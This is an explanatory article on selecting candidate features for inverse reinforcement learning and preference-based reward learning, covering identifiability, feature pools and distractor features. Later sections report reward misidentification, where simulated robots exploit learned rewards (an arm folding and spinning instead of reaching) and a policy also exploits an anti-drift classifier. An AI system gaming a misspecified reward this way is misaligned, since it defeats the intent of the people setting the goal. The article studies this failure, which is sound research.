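# Choosing features for reward inference when it is unknown which ones matter to the expert

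## What does it mean to infer a reward from features?

Reward inference means estimating a reward function from an expert's behaviour or judgements. A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The expert may be a person or a computer policy standing in for one. When the expert provides demonstrations, the problem is usually called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and learns good behaviour from it. When the expert compares two trajectories or answers, each comparison yields a preference label, which records the one the expert preferred.

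People infer rewards because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the curb, and the nuisance of changing lanes too often. Both could drive, but neither believed he could state the exact trade-off. They proposed listing the considerations as features and inferring the weight of each from the expert's driving. They took the list as known, which is a large assumption. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that "which features are good is not known in general."

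### A robot, a mug and a laptop

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a seven-jointed robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. A state consists of the joint angles and the positions of the cup and other objects at one moment. An action moves the arm from one state to the next. A trajectory is a sequence of states, 21 in this simulation, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The reward function assigns a number to each state, and the sum of those numbers along a trajectory is its return. The states, actions, reward function and rule for how actions change the state make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for such problems.

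A feature is a number computed from a state, trajectory or text that the reward may depend on. In the coffee task, the simulated human cares about four features: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. The robot's list also includes features for an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on the table, which this human does not care about. The candidate pool is the full list of features before any are selected.

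The usual way to turn features into a reward is to give each one a weight and add up:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of k feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. A human who wants the arm to stay away from the laptop has a positive weight on laptop distance, and one who wants the cup low over the table has a negative weight on height. Because the formula is linear, the return of a trajectory ξ is w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists each feature's total over the trajectory. The return therefore depends on the trajectory only through these k totals.

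A reward that is linear in its features can still represent nonlinear preferences, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, a feature could measure distance to the laptop up to half a metre and stay constant after that, for a person who stops worrying at that range. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) traces this approach to Ng and Russell, who argued in 2000 that linear rewards keep the computation feasible while the features capture the nonlinearity. The approach therefore depends on having the right features.

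A policy with some randomness in it produces many trajectories, so Abbeel and Ng work with averages. The feature expectations of a policy π are

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

that is, the average running total of each feature when the robot follows π, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The expected return of the policy is then w · μ(π). From this follows a neat guarantee. Suppose a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the two policies differ in expected return by at most ε. The learner can perform as well as the expert, to within ε, while having no idea which of those weights are the true ones. Abbeel and Ng are open about this: their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly." For copying a driver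 that may be good enough. For finding out what the driver cares about, it isn't.

### Two models of the expert

Real experts are inconsistent, so inference needs a model of how reward turns into behaviour with some noise. For demonstrations the standard choice comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from 100,000 miles of GPS data. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. When actions have certain outcomes, their model gives a path ξ the probability

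P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add to one. Two paths with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the derivation. Many distributions over paths reproduce the expert's average feature totals, and the model picks the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further preference among paths.

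Fitting the weights means raising the probability of the observed demonstrations step by step. Each step moves the weights in the direction given by the expert's average feature totals minus the expected totals under the current model. If the weight on laptop distance is too low, the model's paths run closer to the laptop than the expert's do, so the difference is positive and the weight goes up. The process stops when the totals match. IRL takes a lot of computation because finding the expected totals at each step means working out again how an expert with the current weights would behave.

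Economists independently developed much the same exponential formula under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application of IRL they know of is a Google Maps route model with 360 million parameters, based on 110 million trips.

For preference labels the standard model is that of Bradley and Terry, which dates from 1952. The probability that the expert prefers trajectory B to trajectory A is

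P(B preferred to A) = exp(w · φ(B)) / [exp(w · φ(A)) + exp(w · φ(B))]

This model is what the maximum entropy formula gives when there are only two paths to choose from. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought it to modern reinforcement learning by showing people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network but kept the same link from reward to choice. They compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, because the chance that a person prefers one clip depends only on the gap between the two clips' returns, just as the chance that one player beats another depends on the gap between their ratings.

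### One label, several explanations

Take two trajectories and two features. Trajectory A has feature totals (2, 1) and trajectory B has (1, 3). The expert says that B is better. Three quite different sets of weights account for this answer equally well:

| Weights | Return of A | Return of B | Gap | Probability that the expert prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.731 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
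| (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.731 |

With weights (1, 1), the expert values both features. With (0, 0.5), the expert ignores the first feature and values the second, and with (−1, 0), the expert dislikes the first and ignores the second. Going from A to B lowers the first feature by 1 and raises the second by 2, so all weights on the line −w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, including these three, predict this label with the same probability. We therefore cannot tell from the label whether the first feature matters to the expert.

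Asking the expert about a different pair would help, but repeating the question about A and B would not. Let C have totals (2, 1) and D have (1, 1), so that they differ only in the first feature. The expert picks C with probability 0.731 under weights (1, 1), 0.5 under (0, 0.5), and 0.269 under (−1, 0). One answer in favour of C multiplies the odds of (1, 1) over (0, 0.5) by only about 1.5, so several such answers are needed to show clearly whether the first feature matters to the expert.

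### What stays ambiguous however much data there is

Better questions fix the problem in the example, but some ambiguity is more fundamental. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple case in which an agent walks from place A to place B, and an observer cannot tell whether it likes B or dislikes A. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which set out the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, already treated this ambiguity as the key issue and called it degeneracy. If all weights are zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The maximum entropy model rules out that case, because an expert with no preferences would choose among paths at random, but other ambiguities remain.

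One ambiguity is scale, since multiplying all weights by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. In the noisy models, larger weights make the expert's choices more consistent, so doubling the weights in the example raises the choice probability from 0.731 to 0.881. But a careful expert with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences give the same answers, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that a change of scale becomes undetectable once the assumed noise changes with it. Researchers mostly fix the scale by convention; Merker and colleagues keep the length of w at 1 or below. This ambiguity doesn't affect which features are chosen, because rescaling never turns a zero weight into a non-zero one.

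Reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its "potential". Over a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, so their sum depends only on the first and last states. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proved that such an addition never changes which policy is optimal, and that no other kind of addition preserves the optimal policy in every environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the intuition that shaping and scaling together amount to multiplying all returns by a positive number and adding a constant.

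Suppose the pool for the coffee task includes a feature for progress, the discounted distance gained towards the cup's destination in each step. This feature has the form of a shaping term, so the optimal trajectories would be identical whether its weight was 0 or 50, and optimal demonstrations give no evidence on whether the expert cares about progress. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the same holds for noisy maximum entropy experts, even with unlimited data. Comparisons between fragments of trajectories can show whether the expert cares about progress, because fragments may start and stop in different places. This result depends heavily on the noise having precisely the assumed form, which human noise probably does not.

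The last source of ambiguity, and the most common in feature selection, is features that always change together. Suppose the apple sits right beside the laptop in every scene. Distance to the apple and distance to the laptop are then nearly equal, so shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the predictions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for the data to determine the weights of a linear reward: the loss that the learner minimises must curve in every direction around the true weights. If two features are identical, the loss stays flat as weight shifts from one to the other, so the data can't determine how the weight is divided between them.

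How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues show that most data sources are good enough for someone who only wants an optimal policy in the same environment, but that a learned reward may be worthless in an environment that works differently from the one that produced the data. For example, a robot that avoids apples is as good as one that avoids laptops as long as the apple stays beside the laptop. If the apple is moved to the far end of the table, the robot that avoids apples carries coffee over the keyboard. The natural remedy is more varied data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for a noisy expert, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity.

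### Relevant, distractor and missing features

A feature can help predict what the expert will do without the expert caring about it. The expert cares about a feature if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would make the outcome better or worse in the expert's eyes. Distance to the apple, for example, may predict the demonstrations very well even though the expert is indifferent to apples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting error as a spurious correlation, in which the reward favours behaviour that usually goes along with the true objective but has no value in itself. Physical limits can have a similar effect. If the arm's motors are weak, it will move slowly in every demonstration, whether or not anyone wants the coffee to arrive slowly.

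From here on, a relevant feature is one the expert cares about, meaning that the expert's true reward depends on it. In a linear reward, its true weight is not zero. A distractor feature is one in the pool that the true reward does not depend on, though it may correlate with relevant features. In the coffee simulation, anyone can check which features are relevant because the researchers set the true weights. With a human expert, there are no true weights to look up, so a claim that a feature is relevant always rests on inference.

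A missing feature is something the expert cares about that no feature in the pool expresses. If the robot has no measure of the cup's tilt, no choice of weights can directly reward it for keeping the cup upright. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) created such cases on a real robot arm by withholding the feature for the table, the laptop or the cup. Feature selection cannot fill the gap because it only picks from features already in the pool. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) instead has the robot detect that its list is incomplete and ask for help. To teach it about distance from a laptop, a person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. In Abbeel and Ng's setting, if the features capture the reward up to some error, the learner's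 shortfall against the expert is at most proportional to the largest value of that error.

A large pool of candidate features is less likely to miss one that matters, but it also brings in distractors, which can pick up weight by accident. Fitting a reward on every possible subset and keeping the best is feasible only when the pool is small. The eight features of the coffee task give 256 subsets, but each further candidate doubles the count, and 30 candidates give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At one second per fit the search would take 34 years, and one second is far too optimistic for IRL. For example, Baimukashev and colleagues ran 100 rounds of reinforcement learning to fit a single feature set to a simulated pendulum. Knowing that exactly four of the 30 features matter would cut the list to 27,405 subsets, but the number of relevant features is usually unknown too.

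Even with faster computers, trying every subset would not reliably find the right features. With a billion subsets and a few dozen labels, many subsets will fit about equally well, just as three sets of weights fitted the one label above, and the best-scoring subset may come out ahead more by luck than because it reflects what the expert wants. Practical methods therefore have to search far fewer subsets, for instance by penalising weights so that most of them become exactly zero, and they need a reason beyond good fit to prefer one feature to another.

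## Where do the candidate features come from?

Feature selection starts from an existing pool of candidates. Practitioners usually build this pool by asking people who know the domain, expanding the state variables mathematically, or having a neural network or language model supply the candidates. With a real expert, nobody can be sure that the pool includes every feature that matters to them.

### Lists drawn up with specialists

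Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, aimed to capture how a skilled fast-jet pilot handles an aircraft. Pilots can recognise good handling but can't always explain it, so the researchers planned to infer a reward from comparisons between simulated flights. They consulted engineers experienced in aerospace simulation and control, and together they defined 30 features to describe the flights. Some describe the jet alone, such as its altitude, airspeed, thrust and g-force. Most relate the jet to a second, "reference" aircraft, for example by measuring the distance between the two, the closing speed or the difference in heading. Many also have a partner feature that measures the change since the previous second.

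The same list of candidate features had to serve three tasks. The researchers wanted it to be rich enough for all three without being tailored to any one of them or giving the learner too much guidance.

| Task | What the jet has to do | Features in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Turn onto the path of an aircraft flying straight and level, and stay on it | 3: distance, closing speed, difference in upward direction |
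| Chase | Pursue an erratic aircraft, keep it in sight and stay above a safe altitude | 4: distance, line-of-sight error, roll, altitude |
| Land | Approach a runway safely | 13, including altitude, sideways offset, pitch error, g-force and thrust |

Of the 30 features, 27 are distractors for Follow and 17 are distractors for Land. A feature can be relevant in one task and a distractor in another. For example, g-force matters in Land but not in Chase. Thirteen features appear in none of the three rewards.

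The task also affects which features can be told apart. In Land, the reference aircraft marks the ideal touchdown point, at zero altitude. The jet's altitude and its altitude relative to the reference are therefore always equal, so data from that task can't separate their weights. In Chase, the reference aircraft moves, so the two features differ.

The researchers generated the preference labels in this study from formulas they wrote, because collecting labels from pilots would have been expensive. The formulas use only features on the list, so the experiments cannot show whether the engineers listed everything that pilots care about. The reward model must also be able to express how the listed features affect the reward. The Chase formula favours a distance of exactly 20 units and heavily penalises any altitude below 50, and a weighted sum of raw distance and raw altitude can express neither.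 Bewley and colleagues instead fitted reward trees, which are built from threshold rules.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, used the records of 16,502 intensive care patients to infer what clinicians aim for when they treat low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They started with 18 clinical measurements from an earlier prediction study and, in consultation with clinicians, cut the inputs to the reward to five: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate. They had to drop some features because their reward gives a separate value to every combination of low, medium and high readings, which means 3⁵ = 243 values for five features but about 387 million for 18.

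The researchers inferred goals because clinicians can't be expected to list them all. An intensivist might mention raising the patient's blood pressure but not keeping the vasopressor dose low, which matters because the drug has its own risks. Yet none of the five chosen features records the dose, so the inferred reward can't express that goal either. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was one of the five but showed no strong signal. The researchers suggest this is because the treatments don't directly control it. If so, the weak signal is little evidence of whether clinicians care about creatinine, since people's choices reveal little about how much they value outcomes they can't influence.

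Written guidelines can replace interviews as a source of features. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied decisions about when to take patients off a ventilator. They used guidelines from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania to build seven reward components, including whether heart rate and breathing rate stay within set limits and a penalty for each further hour on the ventilator. The treatment records came from a different hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, so the method assumes that clinicians there consider the same things. When Yu and colleagues first tried to match the clinicians' average feature totals, the learning did not converge. They attributed this to features that varied with the length of a patient's stay, which depends on bed shortages and other factors as well as treatment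 goals.

Sometimes the available data determine the candidate features. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) used vital signs and laboratory results that hospitals measure routinely. They used 14 features for low blood pressure, including lactate, but only five for sepsis, without lactate.

All these lists depend on people being able to name what matters, even when they can't say how much it matters. That is easier than writing down a whole reward function, but it may still be too hard. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019), another study of intensive care, states, "Eliciting a full set of considerations from clinicians is hard."

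### Expanding the raw state

The second approach takes the variables that already describe the state, such as joint angles and velocities, and adds products of them, so it needs no interviews. Baimukashev and colleagues use every term up to degree two. For a state with two variables x and y, the candidates are x, y, x², xy and y².

A cart on a track shows why the raw variables are not enough. Let x be the cart's position, with 0 at the centre. One expert holds the cart at the centre, while another moves it back and forth between −1 and 1, spending nearly all the time at the two ends, half at each. The average of x is 0 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the average of x² is 0 for the first and about 1 for the second. The squared term also allows a reward to favour a particular position. A reward of wx always favours going further in one direction, whereas −x² + 2cx is highest at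 x = c.

Baimukashev and colleagues justify the quadratic pool with a short proof. Since maximum entropy IRL matches the learner's average feature values to the expert's, this pool gives, for every pair of state variables sᵢ and sⱼ,

E_expert[sᵢ] = E_learner[sᵢ]  and  E_expert[sᵢsⱼ] = E_learner[sᵢsⱼ]

The first equation makes the means equal. The covariance, which measures how two variables vary together, is

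Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = E[sᵢsⱼ] − E[sᵢ]E[sⱼ]

Both terms on the right are now the same for expert and learner, so the covariances are equal too. When i = j, the covariance is the variance, so the spread of each variable also matches. Baimukashev and colleagues add that a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Matching the mean and covariance therefore amounts to matching the Gaussian approximation, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two quantities.

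The proof concerns the states that the expert visits and doesn't show that the expert's reward is quadratic. Two different patterns of behaviour can also share a mean and a covariance. The expert who moves the cart from end to end has a mean position of 0 and a variance of about 1, and so does an expert whose positions follow a standard bell curve around the centre. Terms of degree three wouldn't separate them, because both patterns are symmetric, which makes the average of x³ 0 for each. The average of x⁴ would, since it is about 1 for the first and 3 for the second.

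Higher degrees make the pool grow quickly. A state with d variables has d terms of degree one, d(d+1)/2 of degree two and d(d+1)(d+2)/6 of degree three. Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, went up to degree three, which adds information about how lopsided the expert's distribution of states is. They worked with four simulated walking and running robots:

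| Robot | State variables | Terms up to degree two | Terms up to degree three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 77 | 363 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 17 | 170 | 1,139 |
| Ant | 27 | 405 | 4,059 |

They had 150 expert trajectories to learn from, so for the Ant even the quadratic pool has more candidates than there are demonstrations.

A pool of 4,059 features can still omit quantities that the reward depends on. The true rewards for these robots depend on the distance moved forward and the torques applied at the joints, but the state contains neither the forward coordinate nor the torques. The pool therefore has no direct measure of either, and the learner has to rely on stand-ins such as velocity. This worked fairly well for the HalfCheetah, where the inferred returns had a correlation of 0.78 with the true ones.

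Polynomial expansion requires no knowledge of the expert's goals, but it assumes that somebody has chosen good state variables and that the reward changes fairly smoothly with them. The features it produces are also harder for a person to judge than a specialist's list. An engineer can say whether a pilot should care about g-force, but would struggle to say whether one of the terms in the inferred HalfCheetah reward belongs there. That term is the square of one state variable times another, with a weight of 1.03.

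### Features that a model learns or proposes

Polynomial features are impractical for images, because a greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 state variables and would give almost 25 million terms up to degree two. A neural network can instead compress the raw input into a shorter list of numbers, which can serve as features. Lee and colleagues trained a network on records of sepsis treatment to imitate the clinicians, then used its learned representation as the features for IRL. This approach requires little prior knowledge of what matters, but it needs enough data to train the network. The learned features have no names, and some may be distractors that merely help to predict a clinician's next action.

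A language model can propose candidate features using prior knowledge from text. *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model summary statistics for every variable in an intensive-care dataset, including how often it is missing and how it correlates with death and with treatment. The model lists the variables it rates as critical, with a reason for each. The researchers repeat this several times and keep the variables chosen often enough, and clinicians check the result. The starting pools held 46 variables for sepsis, 41 for ventilation and 18 for dialysis. Xu and colleagues were designing a reward for good treatment rather than inferring one from clinicians' actions, but the same procedure could supply candidates for inference.

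*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) does infer the reward from expert trajectories. A language model writes reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search improves them. The features are whatever quantities the code computes, so nobody has to list them beforehand. People can read and check the resulting code. Both methods assume that the language model learned something about the domain in training, which is more plausible for blood pressure than for an unlabelled sensor on a new machine.

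### What a small pool misses and a large one lets in

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of what happens when the pool of candidate features is too small. Suppose doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the records leave blood pressure out, standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

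The number of candidate features is a poor guide to whether they include the ones that matter to the expert. On real records of treatment for low blood pressure, Benac and colleagues found that standard IRL matched 63% of clinicians' actions when given 14 clinical variables and the time, and 55% when given the time alone. Adding only the weakly predictive variables to the time raised the 55% by less than half a percentage point. Even the full record may leave out things clinicians saw at the bedside.

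Large pools have the opposite problem, with too many weights for the demonstrations to determine. In the Ant example, 150 trajectories have 150 returns, while the cubic pool has 4,059 weights, so there are at least 3,909 independent ways to change the weights without changing any demonstration's return. Some features will also correlate with trajectory quality by chance. If all 4,059 features were unrelated to quality and to one another, about 200 would still pass the usual 5% significance test across 150 trajectories, and the strongest would probably show a correlation of around 0.3. Real polynomial terms share variables, so the exact numbers would differ, but Baimukashev and colleagues give such spurious correlations as a reason not to use the whole pool. The fast-jet study had far more data per feature, with up to 1,000 preference labels for 30 features.

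When data are plentiful and varied, it is better to start with a large pool of candidate features, because selection can't add a feature that the pool lacks. A specialist's judgement about which features to leave out is more valuable when data are scarce, because there isn't enough evidence to rule them out from the data alone.

Another option is to combine the approaches, for example by expanding a specialist's list. All terms up to degree two in the 30 jet features would make a pool of 495. A linear reward could then favour a distance of 20 in the Chase task, although it still couldn't reproduce the sharp altitude limit. The drawback is that there would be more than 16 times as many candidates to choose from, with the same 1,000 labels.

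## What goes wrong when irrelevant features are included?

A distractor does most of its damage after the fitting, when a policy starts to optimise the learned reward. Suppose the user of the coffee robot cares only about keeping the cup away from the laptop, but the candidate pool also includes the speed at which the robot's wrist turns. The better trajectories in the data happen to have slightly faster wrists, so the learned reward for each step comes out as

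1.0 × distance to the laptop (metres) + 0.05 × wrist speed (radians per second)

Suppose the average laptop distance in the data ranges from 0 to 1 and the average wrist speed from 0 to 2. Wrist speed then adds at most 0.1 to the reward, and can reverse the ranking of two trajectories only if their laptop distances differ by less than 10 centimetres. If the two quantities were independent and spread evenly over these ranges, this reward would rank about 97% of new pairs as the user would.

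A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest return, and it is not limited to the speeds in the data. If the motor can reach 40 radians per second, spinning the wrist adds 2 to the reward at every step, twice as much as the greatest distance from the laptop in the data. If the wrist has room to spin only above the laptop, the policy with the highest return holds the cup there and spins it.

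*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of failure reward misidentification, in which the learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but produces bad behaviour when a policy optimises it.

### Why a distractor gets any weight

An irrelevant feature can correlate with the preference labels by chance when there are few labels, but when there are many, the correlation must come from how the data were produced. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this problem for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In the simple case they analyse, this method amounts to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to differences between the features of the preferred and the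 rejected answer.

Take one relevant feature and one distractor, scaled so that the squared difference between winner and loser averages 1 for each. Let m₁ be the average amount by which winners exceed losers on the relevant feature, m₂ the same for the distractor, and r the average product of the two differences, which measures how closely they go together. As long as the differences in reward are small, the fitted weight on the distractor is proportional to

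(m₂ − r·m₁) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.6 and m₁ = 0.5, the distractor's weight is zero only if m₂ is exactly 0.3. If m₂ is 0.4, the distractor gets a weight of 0.16 and the relevant feature gets 0.41. More data from the same source gives better estimates of m₁, m₂ and r but doesn't change their true values, so Moya and colleagues conclude that more data alone can't remove the distractor's weight.

By their theorem, the weight on the distractor is "generically" non-zero, but there is an important exception. If the expert's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the true reward is linear in the relevant features, then m₂ equals r·m₁ and the weight shrinks to zero as labels accumulate. Real data easily violate these conditions, for example when the reward is nonlinear, the pool lacks a relevant feature, or the judges are biased towards the distractor.

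### Three simulated robots

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks to test how much this matters. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to generate the preference labels.

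For each task they trained an expert policy on the true reward and then made it act at random some of the time, from never to always, to get trajectories of varying quality. Comparing 324 trajectories with one another gave 52,326 preference labels. A neural network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these labels, and a policy then trained on that reward for a million steps. The researchers measured test accuracy on 1,770 pairs drawn from 60 other trajectories. They also trained a policy on the true reward for comparison. The results are averages over three runs:

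| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Policy trained on | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| | | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1.3% |
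| | | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0% |

Under the learned reward, the bad policy gets a higher return than the good one in all three tasks. This rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning failed to find good behaviour, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

In Reacher, the arm folds up and spins very fast instead of reaching for the target. The network takes 13 numbers as input. Five are relevant: the offset between tip and target, and the torques at the two joints. The other eight are distractors, which are the joint angles (as sines and cosines), the angular velocities and the target's coordinates. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher angular velocity, and the network gave velocity a slight positive effect on predicted reward. Like the coffee robot's wrist, the arm could turn far faster than it did in the data.

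The learned reward correctly scores a folded arm below one that reaches the target, unless the folded arm is spinning fast. The test pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs, so they contained no extreme spinning and could not reveal the problem.

Removing the distractors from Reacher improved performance drastically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Test accuracy also rose slightly without them, so the data did contain some evidence against the distractors. But accuracy was a poor predictor of behaviour overall, and in some experiments a model with higher validation accuracy led to worse behaviour.

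More labels didn't solve the problem either. Increasing the labels from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Reacher from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The exception was HalfCheetah, a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward velocity, which is one of the input features. With 7,140 labels or more, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one. Distractors seem to do less harm when a single input feature almost completely explains the preferences.

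### Safeguards that did not work

Tien and colleagues used two standard protections against overfitting. Weight decay penalises the squares of the network's weights, which shrinks them but seldom makes any exactly zero. Early stopping ends training once the validation loss stops improving. The researchers tuned the strength of the weight decay on validation pairs from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. A setting that leaves a small weight on angular velocity looks fine on such pairs. Any method that chooses features, or the strength of a penalty, by held-out accuracy alone therefore risks keeping irrelevant features.

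They also tried to keep the policy close to the states in the reward's training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish those states from the ones the policy visits, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy strayed. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tried, from 0.01 to 10, and the behaviour got even worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier too.

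In a preliminary test of a different approach, they collected new labels as the policy learned. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, labelled them against one another and against the older trajectories, and updated both the reward and the policy. The test error was very low, but the policy still performed badly. This is surprising because new labels on the spinning arm should show that spinning is bad. However, each round allowed only a short update, so the experiment doesn't show that collecting labels this way fails in general.

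### Close to the truth in one place, far from it in another

Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance between a learned reward and the true reward to see where the learned reward goes wrong. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues designed EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) to compare two reward functions without training a policy, and to ignore differences that don't affect which policy is optimal.

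The calculation has two steps. The first removes any reward shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If somebody adds a shaping term to R, the average in brackets changes by exactly the opposite amount, so C stays the same. The second step takes a set of transitions, computes C for both rewards on each of them, and finds the correlation ρ between the two lists. The distance is

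EPIC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they agree up to scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. The guarantee requires the transitions used to compute the distance to cover those that the optimal policies for both rewards would make.

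They showed why this condition matters using a reward called Mirage, in a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was below 0.001 on transitions from an expert policy, 0.017 on transitions from random movement, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which visited the spot more often. A policy trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

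Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in rewards that nobody had designed to be deceptive. They compared two sizes of reward network:

| Reward network | EPIC distance on the reward's training states | EPIC distance on states visited during optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (two hidden layers) | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger (three hidden layers) | 0.210 | 0.707 |

For the larger network, these distances correspond to a correlation with the true reward of 0.91 on the training states and zero on the states the policy later visited. Its greater capacity helped it fit the training data more closely but made its reward estimates worse on the states the policy visited.

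*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC distance's averaging step evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. Some of the measured distance may therefore come from transitions that never occur. EPIC also needs the true reward or a good substitute for it, so it can't directly test whether a reward learned from a human expert is right.

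### Noisy labels make it worse

The labels in the main experiment were perfectly consistent. Tien and colleagues then simulated four kinds of imperfect expert. One chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the early part of each trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and one picked the wrong trajectory 10% of the time. Policies performed far worse with noisy labels. Test accuracy stayed high, and with the Bradley-Terry expert and the one who skipped pairs, it was at least as high as with the perfect expert.

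The noise could be small, with the Bradley-Terry expert giving the wrong answer in fewer than 3% of comparisons. Noise and distractors together did particularly severe damage in Feeding. On the training states, the reward learned from noisy labels had a lower EPIC distance (0.136) than the one learned from perfect labels (0.165), so it looked better. On states visited during optimisation, the order reversed, with 0.164 for noisy labels and 0.130 for perfect ones. These gaps are modest and come from three runs, but the reversal fits the pattern for network size.

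### Removing features has risks too

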